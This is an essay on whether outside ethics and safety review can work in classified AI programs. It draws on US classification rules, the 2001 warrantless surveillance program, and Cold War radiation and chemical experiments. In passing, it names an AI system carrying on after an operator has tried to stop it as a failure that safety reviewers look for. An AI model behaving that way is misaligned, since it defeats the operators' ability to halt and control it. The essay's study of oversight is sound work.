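# Can Ethics and Safety Review Work Inside Classified AI Programs?

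## Secrecy, ethics review and safety review: the terms

In a classified AI program, a government develops, tests or uses an artificial intelligence system and keeps the system, its data or its purpose secret for national security reasons. Armed forces and intelligence agencies run such programs to sift intelligence, follow events on a battlefield and help commanders make decisions. In open work, an outside body, such as a hospital's ethics committee or a nuclear regulator, often has to review projects that could hurt people. The question of whether outsiders can do the same for secret work is much older than AI. Most of the public evidence is American, because the United States has published more about its secret programs than other governments have.

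### How classification works

Classified information is information that a government has formally judged would harm national security if released, and that only approved people may see. In the United States, most of the rules come from the president rather than Congress. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, one of which covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that bear on national security. A test result showing that a military AI model fails under some condition fits that category well, so a safety reviewer's finding can be as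 secret as the model. The reviewer's notes can be too, because anyone who summarizes classified material has to carry its markings over to the new document.

Under the order, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Only authorized holders, meaning people who already have access to a document, may challenge a marking they think is improper. An outsider can request a declassification review of a document but must know enough about it to ask.

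To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know." A clearance is official approval to see information up to a given level. A need to know means that the person's task requires that particular information, so a Top Secret clearance alone does not let someone browse Top Secret files.

Some programs, called special access programs, require ordinary clearances and also keep their own lists of admitted people. Only a few senior officials can create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules would not protect it. The Information Security Oversight Office, a part of the National Archives that oversees the whole classification system, has a right of access to these programs, but the head of an agency may limit that access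 to the office's director and one employee or, for extraordinarily sensitive programs, to the director alone.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, by Lauren Harper (September 2026), describes nuclear weapons information as the most notable exception to a classification system that rests almost wholly on executive order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes this information Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to decide to classify it.

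A senior, cleared official whose job is to review a program can still not be given access to it. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect certain international calls and messages without a court order, and to carry out other activities that stayed secret. The inspectors general of five agencies, who audit and investigate their own agencies and also report to Congress, later pieced together the history. According to their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, was responsible for judging whether the program was legal. Jay Bybee headed that office from November 2001 to March 2003, but his deputy, John Yoo, wrote the opinions.

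Bybee never saw them. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, told investigators that the president personally decided which non-operational people to "read in", meaning admit to a restricted program with a briefing and, usually, a signed agreement. Yoo was the only person read in at the Office of Legal Counsel, and Bybee learned from the press that his own deputy had worked on the program. Lack of a clearance does not explain Bybee's exclusion, because he signed a top-secret opinion on CIA interrogation methods in August 2002. The NSA's own inspector general, whose office was responsible for monitoring the program, also had no access until August 2002, according to agency reports discussed in the blog emptywheel's *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*.

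### What each kind of review asks

In an ethics review, people outside a project judge whether it treats those affected acceptably. They look mainly at consent (whether people agreed to take part and understood what they were agreeing to) and fairness (whether the burden falls on those who are badly placed to refuse, such as prisoners or soldiers). In a safety review, people outside a project judge whether a system could cause serious unintended harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Safety reviewers of an AI system look for dangerous failures, such as mistaking an ambulance for a missile launcher or carrying on after an operator has tried to stop it.

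A project can pass safety review and fail ethics review, or the reverse. A face recognition system that never makes a mistake may still be an unacceptable way to track people who have done nothing wrong. An experiment may use a machine with a faulty off switch even though all its volunteers gave informed consent.

Current American policy for military and intelligence AI makes a similar division. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, has an "assurance" pillar, which requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and an "accountability" pillar, which bars using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. Both duties stay with the agencies, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for the second, so this is internal supervision rather than outside review.

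Ethics review has a standard procedure, at least for research on people. An institutional review board (IRB) is the committee that must approve such research under US rules before it starts. Those rules are known as the Common Rule, a federal policy of 1991, since revised, that most agencies follow. In outline it works like this:

1. The researcher writes a protocol describing who will take part, what will happen to them and what could go wrong, and sends it to the board with the consent form.
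2. The board's staff sort the applications. Some low-risk studies are exempt, and a single experienced member can approve others. The rest go to a full meeting.
3. The board has at least five members. At least one must be a non-scientist, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest take no part in the decision.
4. Members check that the risks are as low as sound design allows and reasonable in relation to the benefits, that the choice of subjects is fair, and that the consent form tells people what they need to know.
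5. A majority of those present approves the study, demands changes or refuses. The institution's managers can stop a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has refused.
6. Once the study is running, the board looks again at the riskier ones at least once a year. It can suspend or end a study, and it must keep its records for at least three years after the research finishes.

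IRB review protects research subjects, which leaves out many of the people a classified AI system affects. If a targeting system mistakes a driver for a combatant, for example, an IRB would have no reason to consider the case, because the driver was not enrolled in a study.

Agencies have nothing as settled for AI safety. In its June memorandum, the White House gave the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security work, "at appropriate classification levels".

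### Five conditions for review to function

The IRB procedure depends on five things, and a safety reviewer depends on them just as much:

1. The project reaches the reviewer.
2. The reviewer gets the facts.
3. The reviewer can understand them and is independent of the project.
4. An objection can stop or change the work.
5. A record survives for later judgment.

The 2001 surveillance program strained all of these. Bybee was not told about it. On the facts, the Offices of the Inspectors General found that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe the scope of some of the activities they approved. Understanding and independence suffered because Yoo did the work alone, without the office's usual rigorous peer review, while consulting directly with the White House. Bybee described him as "the White House's guy" on national security.

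After Yoo left in 2003, new officials read the opinions and objected that the legal analysis was deficient. The White House counsel then certified a renewal of the program without the Justice Department's agreement. The White House agreed to modify the program only after officials at the department and the FBI considered resigning. An objection could therefore change the program, but few reviewers would be ready to resign over one.

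The record was stronger than the rest, because investigators interviewed about 200 people and read thousands of documents. But Yoo, Attorney General John Ashcroft and the former CIA director George Tenet were among those who declined an interview or did not respond, and the inspectors general never established how Yoo had come to advise the White House directly.

Classification can keep a project, or the facts about it, from a reviewer. It can also weaken the reviewer's independence. Under the 2009 order, an agency head or a designee decides who is eligible for access, so in practice the agency under review can often choose its reviewer, or at least turn one away.

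### Three kinds of classified AI program

How far the conditions hold depends a good deal on who built the system.

The government builds some AI systems itself. The White House memorandum directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can, and allows them to develop it internally where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The data, code and test results for an internally developed system may exist only inside the agency, which would leave a reviewer without a clearance nothing to examine.

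Others are commercial models running on classified networks, a practice that has grown quickly. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The approval covers Impact Level 6 networks, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). Outsiders can often test a public version of such a model, but they cannot see how the military has adapted it, what data it works on or what people ask of it.

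A commercial model also brings in a second party that knows something about the work and may object to it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is fighting in court. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The company's objection became public, which is rare for anything on a classified network, but it changed only the supplier.

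OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different arrangement, in which the company reviews how its customer uses its models. It says the models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates, and that this lets the company "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. This is a contractor's account of its own contract. It is also unclear what OpenAI could do if it found a violation, because the June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

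The remaining kind is a secret project to build a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. As far as public sources show, this is still a proposal. People who discuss it usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The White House has moved in the general direction of such a project by asking for a plan for advanced AI computing facilities built to high security requirements. In October 2026 President Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). That membership suggests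 a body of senior officials rather than a laboratory. A real secret frontier project would be the hardest kind to review, because it would have no public version to test and would probably hire many of the people best able to understand it.

### What outsiders can see

Evidence on these questions comes partly from declassified records and the inquiries based on them, above all ACHRE, the presidential inquiry of 1994 and 1995 into radiation experiments on people. Published rules set out what officials should do but reveal very little about what they did. Inspectors general publish some of their findings, and researchers have run experiments on how much an auditor can find with limited access. Claims about a secret frontier AI project can rest only on arguments, because there is no direct evidence about one.

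Sometimes the review is secret too. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An outsider who hears that a model has passed such an evaluation therefore does not know what the evaluation required.

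The evidence is biased mainly because the public sees only the secret programs that somebody later exposed or released, often after a lawsuit. A news organization sued for the records that revealed the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The surveillance program's inspectors general published a short unclassified report in 2009 and kept the full one secret. The Justice Department's inspector general's office (DOJ OIG) released a partly declassified version of its own report only after The New York Times sued.

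It is hard to say whether the known cases make review look better or worse than it is. Reporters and litigants pursue scandals, and a board that quietly stops a bad project gets no coverage, so the known cases probably make review look worse than it usually is. But agencies have a large say in what they release, and the worst cases may still be classified. The total number of cases is also unknown. The last government-wide count of classification decisions, cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is from 2017. It recorded 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million more that carried existing classifications into new documents. The oversight office then stopped reporting the totals because the agencies' figures were so poor. The known cases can therefore show that a safeguard can fail in a certain way, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

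Access to the older records may be getting worse as well. Inboden (2020), a member of the CIA's Historical Review Panel, warned in the memo *The Classification Crisis, from Tooth to Tail* that the backlog of documents awaiting release was growing and that a large volume of electronic records would soon add to it. Unless an official sets an earlier date, the 2009 order provides for release after 10 years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. An AI document classified in 2026 would therefore be due for release between 2036 and 2051, or later if the agency obtains an exemption.

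## What declassified records of American experiments show

The fullest public record of ethics and safety decisions inside secret programs comes from the early Cold War, when American agencies sponsored experiments that exposed people to radiation. ACHRE, the presidential inquiry into those experiments, could read the secret files and had a mandate to judge the conduct they described.

### How the inquiry worked

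*American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, a 1986 staff report from the congressional Energy Conservation and Power Subcommittee, described experiments on about 695 people but attracted little attention. In November 1993 the Albuquerque Tribune ran a series by Eileen Welsome on hospital patients whom government-sponsored researchers had injected with plutonium. According to the physicians' group IPPNW (2023), Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary acknowledged at a press conference on December 7 that these and other experiments had involved 600 to 800 people, and promised to release documents. President Clinton appointed the committee in January 1994.

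The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had fourteen members, all private citizens, according to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*. One represented the general public, and the rest were experts in bioethics, radiation medicine, epidemiology, public health, history and law. Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the committee. Its mandate covered human radiation experiments from 1944, the year of the first known plan for one, to 1974, when the federal health department adopted rules for research on people. The mandate also covered cases in which the government deliberately released radiation into the environment.

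Clinton ordered every agency involved to hand over any document that might help, secret or not. The committee called this access unprecedented. It held sixteen public meetings, heard more than 200 witnesses and reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents. The Pentagon alone sent about 10,000 records and arranged the declassification of more than 1,200, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records 1944-1994*. But the committee did this work twenty years after the period it studied had ended, too late to stop any of the experiments.

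The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had to decide whether the experiments met the ethical standards of their own time as well as those of the 1990s. It applied three criteria: basic moral principles that hold in any period, such as not deceiving people; the agencies' own policies at the time; and the rules of professional ethics that doctors then widely accepted. Using the agencies' own policies largely answers the complaint that the committee judged the 1940s by later morals, because if an agency had a written consent rule and its researchers ignored it, the agency failed by its own standard.

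Missing files limited what ACHRE could learn. When it started work, it knew of no archive or set of archives that would yield even a reasonably complete list of experiments. It eventually identified nearly 4,000, but for the great majority it found only fragments, usually without the subjects' names or doses. Some potentially important collections had evidently been lost or destroyed years before. The committee therefore studied eight categories of experiment through selected cases, which can't be used to estimate a failure rate for all the experiments. Most of the nearly 4,000 were tracer studies, in which a doctor gives someone a small amount of radioactive material and follows it through the body. ACHRE thought most of these studies were unlikely to have caused physical harm.

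### The plutonium injections

The Manhattan Project had workers handling plutonium, and its doctors wanted to know how the body distributes and excretes it so that they could protect them. Between 1945 and 1947, ACHRE found, researchers injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium, six with uranium and five with polonium, another radioactive metal. They did not expect any of these patients to benefit medically. What the plutonium patients knew seems to have varied from one hospital to the next:

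| Hospital | Plutonium patients | What the evidence suggests about consent |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1 | A physician who said he gave the injection reported that the patient, Ebb Cade, had not consented. |
| University of Chicago | 3 | An investigator recalled telling patients that the substance was "not necessarily" for their benefit but might help others. |
| University of California | 3 | By a secondhand account, doctors described a new substance resembling ones that had controlled growth processes in other patients. A 1946 letter suggests that some patients knew nothing of the injection. |
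| University of Rochester | 11 | Recollections and documents suggest that none of them knew they were in an experiment that could not help them. |

Even the Chicago wording was misleading, because "not necessarily" implies some chance of benefit and there was none.

The evidence is thin in places. Much of it comes from interviews that government investigators conducted in 1974, almost thirty years after the injections, and one member of the committee did not share the majority's reading. That reading rests partly on how officials behaved later. When the government ran follow-up studies in 1973, officials hid the purpose from two surviving patients. They falsely told the physician of another patient, Elmer Allen, and the relatives of dead patients that the studies concerned past medical treatment. ACHRE reasoned that officials probably would not have lied if the patients had known about the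 injections and agreed to them at the start. The inference is fair but not proof, because officials might also have lied to avoid publicity about experiments that some patients had accepted.

The researchers took more care over risk than over consent. They had no reason to expect immediate effects from the plutonium, but it could cause cancer in ten or twenty years, so they looked for patients who seemed likely to die sooner. At Chicago, where the doses were highest, all three patients appear to have been terminally ill. Elsewhere, some patients had been misdiagnosed, and a few at Rochester were still alive more than twenty years later. The committee could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed any particular patient.

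ACHRE judged the injections unethical, with a possible exception for the polonium patients, who reportedly volunteered. It accepted that security might have required doctors to hide the name of a classified substance, but they could still have told patients that the injection was an experiment, would not help them and carried a risk of cancer. Members of the public had written to the government volunteering for radiation research. Secrecy therefore didn't rule out consent, at least for this experiment.

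### A consent rule that kept experiments secret

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency, took over from the Manhattan Project on January 1, 1947. When its officials learned of the injections, they wrote rules for future experiments and kept the past experiments secret. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* traces the decision to keep them secret through a single report on two of the Chicago patients.

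In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying the report because he thought it revealed nothing beyond what the declassification guide allowed. On February 28, 1947, an AEC declassification officer refused. The officer thought it unlikely that the doctors had acted without consent, but the report didn't mention any. The officer wrote that unless the right legal papers existed, the experimenters and the government were exposed to "a devastating lawsuit," and that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would make a very poor impression on the public. In March the head of the AEC's Medical Division, Major Brundage, sided with the public relations staff against release, and the AEC reclassified the report.

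Hoylande Young, the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory, tried again in July. She reported that the directors of the laboratory's biology and health divisions, one of whom had co-written the report, thought releasing it would not harm the national interest. The AEC refused again, this time on the ground that the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment. Friedell and the Argonne directors knew the science and saw no security problem, but the officials who overruled them were worried about public reaction and lawsuits.

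By then the AEC had a general instruction to the same effect. On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote that the agency should not release any document on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits, and should classify such documents as secret. He added that the general manager had prohibited further work of this kind, according to a transcript posted by the blogger Valtin (2012).

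That same month, the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set out its consent rule in a letter. Researchers had to expect that an experiment might have a therapeutic effect. At least two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood the explanation and was willing. In November Wilson restated the terms, this time requiring the patient's own "informed consent in writing." He was replying to Robert Stone, one of the doctors involved in the California injections, who had asked about declassifying medical papers.

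Applying the rule to declassification also kept experiments hidden. In 1947 the AEC's Medical Board of Review, which was examining the agency's medical research, had to advise on when the AEC could release reports of secret experiments. ACHRE found that the board answered, in secret, by invoking informed consent. The AEC could therefore release a report only if the experiment had offered the patient some hope of benefit and the patient had consented. All seventeen plutonium injections carried out before Wilson's letters met neither condition.

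This made a protection meant for patients a reason not to inform them. It also skewed the public record, because outsiders could read only about the experiments that had followed the rules. A researcher who surveyed the AEC's published work in 1950 would have formed too favorable a view of the agency's experiments.

Few of the researchers bound by the rule seem to have received it. ACHRE found that the AEC evidently gave it "minimal distribution" among its own researchers, though there is no count of how many had a copy. In March 1951 Shields Warren, the head of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, was still spelling out the conditions in a letter to a staff member at Los Alamos, the AEC's weapons laboratory. The letter is consistent with the rule having barely circulated.

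The rule also didn't stop researchers from injecting Elmer Allen, the eighteenth plutonium patient, after Wilson's April letter. Two physicians attested that they had explained the experimental nature of the procedure and that Allen had agreed, which is close to the certificate that Wilson required. But the rule also required an expected benefit to the patient, and nobody expected the plutonium to help Allen. ACHRE doubted that anyone had told him this.

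The AEC's own papers openly record its concern about publicity and legal claims. In September 1947, Albert Holland, the acting medical adviser, proposed limiting unclassified research to work that would not cause "mass hysteria" or claims against the agency. ACHRE found that public relations and insurance officials reviewed medical research reports before declassification until at least April 1949. In February 1948, insurance staff considered whether one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees and judged the risk tolerable. Meanwhile, AEC officials maintained publicly that secrecy should go no further than national security required.

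ACHRE allowed for the more charitable possibility that some officials believed a public outcry would endanger the weapons program and therefore the country. The documents don't show how many did. But almost any embarrassing fact about a military program could count as a security threat by that reasoning.

Declassification staff also flagged harmless material. In May 1947 they were counting routine checks on plant workers as human experiments. Harold Hodge, a pharmacologist at Rochester, protested in 1948 that a chapter under review contained no human experimentation "unless you would class measuring a man's height" as an example.

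The AEC's officials met two of the five conditions for review fairly well. They had many, if not all, of the facts about the injections, and they could understand them. They were not independent, because their agency might have been sued. They also acted too late to stop the first seventeen injections, and they withheld the record from the people who might have used it to object. In 1950 Wright Langham of Los Alamos and the Rochester doctors wrote a full account of the plutonium work. Shields Warren approved classifying it as Confidential and limiting its circulation. The findings shaped safety procedures for plutonium workers, but the public could not get the account until 1971, when the AEC downgraded it to "Official Use Only" at the urging of the scientist Patricia Durbin. After that, someone who knew to ask for it might get it.

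### An objection that stopped an experiment

Officials working in secret turned down one large proposal. In 1949, medical advisers to a project for a nuclear-powered aircraft recommended radiation experiments on human volunteers to learn how much radiation an air crew could tolerate. The advisers wanted the research to be unclassified, but the Pentagon's committees debated it in private. ACHRE's copy of one transcript, from May 1950, was marked Confidential and stamped declassified in 1994.

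The Department of Defense later reconstructed the debate from the committees' papers. A joint panel on atomic medicine supported the experiments, and the Committee on Medical Sciences above it did too at first. That committee withdrew its support in February 1950 after learning that the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine was opposed, but restored it in May. In November an Army general, James Cooney, proposed giving 200 service volunteers whole-body doses in a range he presumed to be safe. The AEC division's advisory board discussed the proposal at a meeting and concluded that animal experiments and data from patients would be enough and that human experiments were not justified. By the end of the year the two agencies had agreed not to go ahead.

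Unlike the AEC's officials in the plutonium case, the objectors here heard about the experiment before it began, knew the science, and worked for a different agency from the one that wanted the results. Their refusal also mattered because the Pentagon's director of medical services had said in August that research on radiation doses was a matter for the AEC.

From 1951 the Air Force instead paid for studies of patients already receiving radiation treatment at the MD Anderson Hospital in Houston, measuring their symptoms and their performance on mental and physical tasks. It explained that "top military authority" had forbidden experiments designed for the purpose and that patients were the only remaining source of human data. The Air Force did not pay for the radiation itself, so this project was much milder than General Cooney's. Still, it shows how a sponsor can respond to a refusal by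 redesigning the work so that the refusal no longer covers it.

### The Wilson memorandum and TOP HAT

Defense Secretary Charles E. Wilson gave the Pentagon its own consent rule. By 1952, Pentagon officials were worried mainly about suspected Soviet advances in chemical and biological weapons, and several committees wanted to test defenses on people. Stephen Jackson, a Pentagon lawyer, recommended adopting the Nuremberg Code, the ten principles that American judges had set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors of crimes that included experiments on prisoners. Anna Rosenberg, an assistant secretary of defense, asked that subjects give written consent in front of a witness.

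Wilson signed the result, the Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), on February 26, 1953. It covered research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, and its main terms were these:

- Each subject had to consent voluntarily, in a signed and witnessed document, after learning the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and hazards.
- Researchers could not begin if they had prior reason to expect death or disabling injury. The Nuremberg Code had left a possible exception for doctors who experiment on themselves, and Wilson's version dropped it.
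- The subject could leave on reaching a physical or mental limit, and the scientist in charge had to be ready to stop if continuing seemed likely to cause injury, disability or death.
- Prisoners of war could not take part under any circumstances.
- The secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force had to approve each experiment and its leader in writing, and inform the secretary of defense.

On paper, this largely met the five conditions. A proposal had to reach a senior official before work began, and that official could refuse it. Independence was the weak point, because the same official ran the service that wanted the results.

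The memorandum was also Top Secret. Wilson addressed it to the three service secretaries and sent copies to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Research and Development Board. Researchers and soldiers without a Top Secret clearance could not read the document that set out the researchers' duties and the soldiers' rights. A stamp on the surviving copy shows that officials declassified it on August 22, 1975, more than 22 years later.

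The Army took four months to turn the memorandum into its own guidelines, issued in June 1953. The Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993) summarizes a report on what followed by James Taylor and William Johnson, who examined the Army's chemical tests for its inspector general in 1975. The guidelines applied to chemical, biological and radiological testing and required the secretary of the Army to approve every project. But they did not describe which kinds of experiment counted, which Taylor and Johnson called a "loophole" that allowed "selective compliance."

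In August 1953 the Army submitted seven projects for approval: five on nerve agents, one on the choking gas phosgene, and one on blister agents and other chemicals. It did not submit Operation TOP HAT, a "local field exercise" at Fort McClellan in Alabama, in which members of the Chemical Corps took part in tests of ways to decontaminate people and equipment exposed to biological agents, mustard gas and nerve gas. The men had not volunteered, and nobody had informed them. The Army argued that the exercise fell within their "line of duty" and so was not research that needed a protocol.

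TOP HAT fails the most basic of the five conditions, because the project never reached the reviewer. It is less clear how much of that was due to secrecy. Taylor and Johnson's main conclusion was that secrecy, which covered even the guidelines, left ample room for ignorance, misinterpretation and outright disregard. But some of the people who ran the tests knew a rule was coming and wanted an exemption from it. At a meeting in March 1953 at Edgewood Arsenal, the Army's chemical warfare center, participants had already recommended that "nonhazardous" tests should not need approval, and gave as an example a training exercise in which men in gas masks walked through a chamber full of mustard gas. An unclassified rule with the same loophole might well have let TOP HAT through, although soldiers who had read it would have had grounds to complain.

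Proposals that did reach the secretary of the Army often left out key facts. One, on how the human respiratory tract retains nerve gas, did not name the nerve agents involved and was approved after a cursory review. By 1955 the Army was getting approval for general types of research rather than for specific protocols. In 1957 researchers tested more potent nerve agents without seeking approval, arguing that they were extending projects approved years earlier. In 1959 the secretary, Wilber Brucker, gave blanket approval to all work with "non-lethal incapacitating agents." Approval was required throughout this period, but it became less and less of a check on the research. After an outcry in Congress and the press, the Army suspended all research on human volunteers in 1975.

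### Cover stories and informal secrecy

Most of the nearly 4,000 experiments were never secret, so classification explains less of this history than one might expect. ACHRE found that after about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people. In 1951 President Truman limited classification to matters of national security, which in principle stopped the AEC from classifying information to avoid embarrassment or liability, as it had done before. In May 1955 the AEC's medical advisers said that under 5 percent of its medical program was classified. The AEC also openly promoted the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine.

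Officials could still ask people to keep quiet. In 1951 the Air Force's surgeon general, Harry Armstrong, passed on findings about whole-body radiation, noting that they were not classified but "should not be given general publicity." George LeRoy, a medical school dean who advised the AEC, told a Senate hearing in 1955 that considerable information had not reached doctors and scientists "for one reason or another." As late as the early 1970s, officials reportedly cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections.

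In the early 1950s, researchers studying fallout, the radioactive debris from bomb tests, collected human tissue to study how much fallout people were absorbing. They used cover stories for some of this work, including the collection of bones from stillborn infants. Those involved told themselves that they weren't actively deceiving anyone, because part of what they said was true. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found documents in which officials gave public relations as a reason for keeping the sampling secret. It had more trouble finding a national security reason in documents from the time, and surviving participants struggled to reconstruct one in 1995.

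A cover story keeps the facts from a reviewer and hides that anything is missing. If a hospital committee had reviewed a request for infant bones, it would have been judging the cover story and could have approved, in good faith, something quite different from what the researchers were doing.

The AEC also falsely denied sponsoring human experiments, even though its own Isotopes Division was publicly advertising their success and anyone could have checked. ACHRE could not determine why the AEC made these denials.

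Settlements could also help keep experiments secret. In 1955, the Army secretly paid half of an $18,000 settlement to the family of Harold Blauer, who had died after a New York state psychiatric institute gave him drugs for Army research. The state, which owned the institute, never disclosed the Army's part. According to ACHRE, the Army and the CIA, which ran its own drug experiments, both feared that publicity might stop their secret programs.

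Informal secrecy limits what a cleared outside reviewer can do. ACHRE recommended that independent panels with security clearances approve any classified research on human subjects, and such a panel could have read the AEC's files on the plutonium patients. But a clearance does little to help a reviewer learn about an unclassified study that the people running it prefer not to mention.

### How much harm came from secrecy

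Much of the misconduct in these records would probably have happened without secrecy. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that doctors in the 1940s and 1950s commonly used patients in research without their knowledge or consent. Some of the experiments the committee criticized, such as the total-body irradiations at the University of Cincinnati, were highly publicized. So the lack of consent in the plutonium injections is not good evidence that secrecy causes researchers to skip consent.

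Secrecy had a clearer effect on what happened afterward. It kept the AEC's consent rule from researchers who might have followed it, and it kept patients and their families from learning about the injections until the 1970s, by which time many of the patients had died. ACHRE concluded that in a few cases the government had denied people the chance to seek redress by keeping the truth from them. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgment that the radiation had probably done less harm than the initial secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public. This comparison is a judgment because cancer risk and lost trust have no common scale, and the missing dose records make the physical harm hard to estimate.

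The experiments did better on safety than on ethics. ACHRE found that the government and its researchers had substantial success in keeping risks low, especially in work with radioisotopes, where local committees reviewed their use in people. The government and researchers paid little attention to whether they chose subjects fairly. One likely reason for the difference is that low doses suited everyone, whereas asking for consent meant telling outsiders what the experiment was.

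Government researchers studied uranium miners as they dug ore for the weapons program, in air with far more radon, a radioactive gas, than the level known to be hazardous. The government knew of the danger but did not require the mines to be ventilated or adequately warn the men. At least several hundred miners died of lung cancer.

ACHRE also found that, even where secrecy was justified at first, agencies often did not create or keep the records that would later have let people learn what had happened to them. This distorted the count of deliberate radiation releases. In late 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported thirteen. After the Defense and Energy departments searched their files, ACHRE put the number between 1944 and 1974 at several hundred. The agencies had carried them out in secret, mostly to test equipment and weapons or to see how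 radiation spreads. People had been asking about the releases for well over a decade, but some of the information came out only during ACHRE's inquiry.

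## Comparisons with Britain and with research done in the open

American doctors often skipped consent in the early Cold War whether or not their work was secret, so judging how much harm secrecy did requires comparing the secret records with other cases.

If secrecy caused the failures, researchers who worked in the open in the same years should have treated people better, and critics who could read about a bad study should have been able to stop it fairly soon. If the norms of the time caused them, or review boards too weak to resist those norms, open research should show much the same failures. Bad studies would have continued for years while publicly known, and conduct would have improved in both secret and open research once the norms or the boards changed.

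Both explanations could be partly right. Secrecy might have little effect on how a study begins but greatly delay the point at which anyone is held accountable for it. The comparisons are rough, because military laboratories mostly tested healthy servicemen while hospitals studied sick people, and outsiders find failures more easily in published work.

### Porton Down

Britain has had a chemical defence laboratory at Porton Down, in Wiltshire, since the First World War. Dstl, the government laboratory that now runs the site, says in *The Truth About Porton Down* that more than 20,000 volunteers have taken part in studies there. In the early 1950s, scientists at Porton Down exposed hundreds of servicemen to sarin, a nerve agent that can kill by stopping breathing.

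Outside scientists who could see the program's secret results sat on the government's Chemical Defence Advisory Board, and its Biology Committee discussed tests on people. But their job was to give scientific advice on a program the government wanted, which is different from judging whether it treated the volunteers acceptably.

In late April 1953 a 300-milligram dose of sarin put one serviceman into a coma. He recovered, and the scientists cut the dose to 200 milligrams. On May 6 they gave that dose to Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old Royal Air Force engineer. The Independent's *Inquest opens into 1953 Porton Down death* describes how Maddison walked into a sealed chamber in a gas mask and the scientists dripped 20 drops of sarin onto cloth on his arm. After 23 minutes he said he felt "pretty queer." He soon lost consciousness and died later that day, according to the University of Kent's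 *Cold War at Porton Down*.

The government halted the nerve agent tests and asked a small committee under the physiologist Edgar Adrian, president of the Royal Society, whether to resume them. The committee met in secret and supported resuming them with lower dose limits, which the laboratory did in 1954. Dstl says Maddison is the only member of the British armed forces to have died as a direct result of tests at Porton. That is the government's account of its own laboratory, and other veterans have blamed the tests for later illnesses, but it is consistent with the new limits having prevented further deaths. The secret review seems to have made the tests safer within about a year.

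Accountability took far longer. The Wiltshire coroner held the inquest, the legal inquiry into the death, in private on national security grounds. The verdict of "misadventure," meaning roughly that a lawful act had accidentally caused the death, stood for half a century.

Continued complaints from veterans led to a police investigation in the late 1990s. By 2002 Maddison's family and other veterans had won a High Court ruling against the old verdict and an order for a new inquest. In 2003 prosecutors announced that they had advised against criminal charges over the tests, according to Statewatch's *Cover-up over Porton Down "volunteer" sarin experiments*. The new inquest opened in public in May 2004, and the jury heard 64 days of evidence. In November it decided that the state had unlawfully killed Maddison through the "application of a nerve agent in a non-therapeutic experiment."

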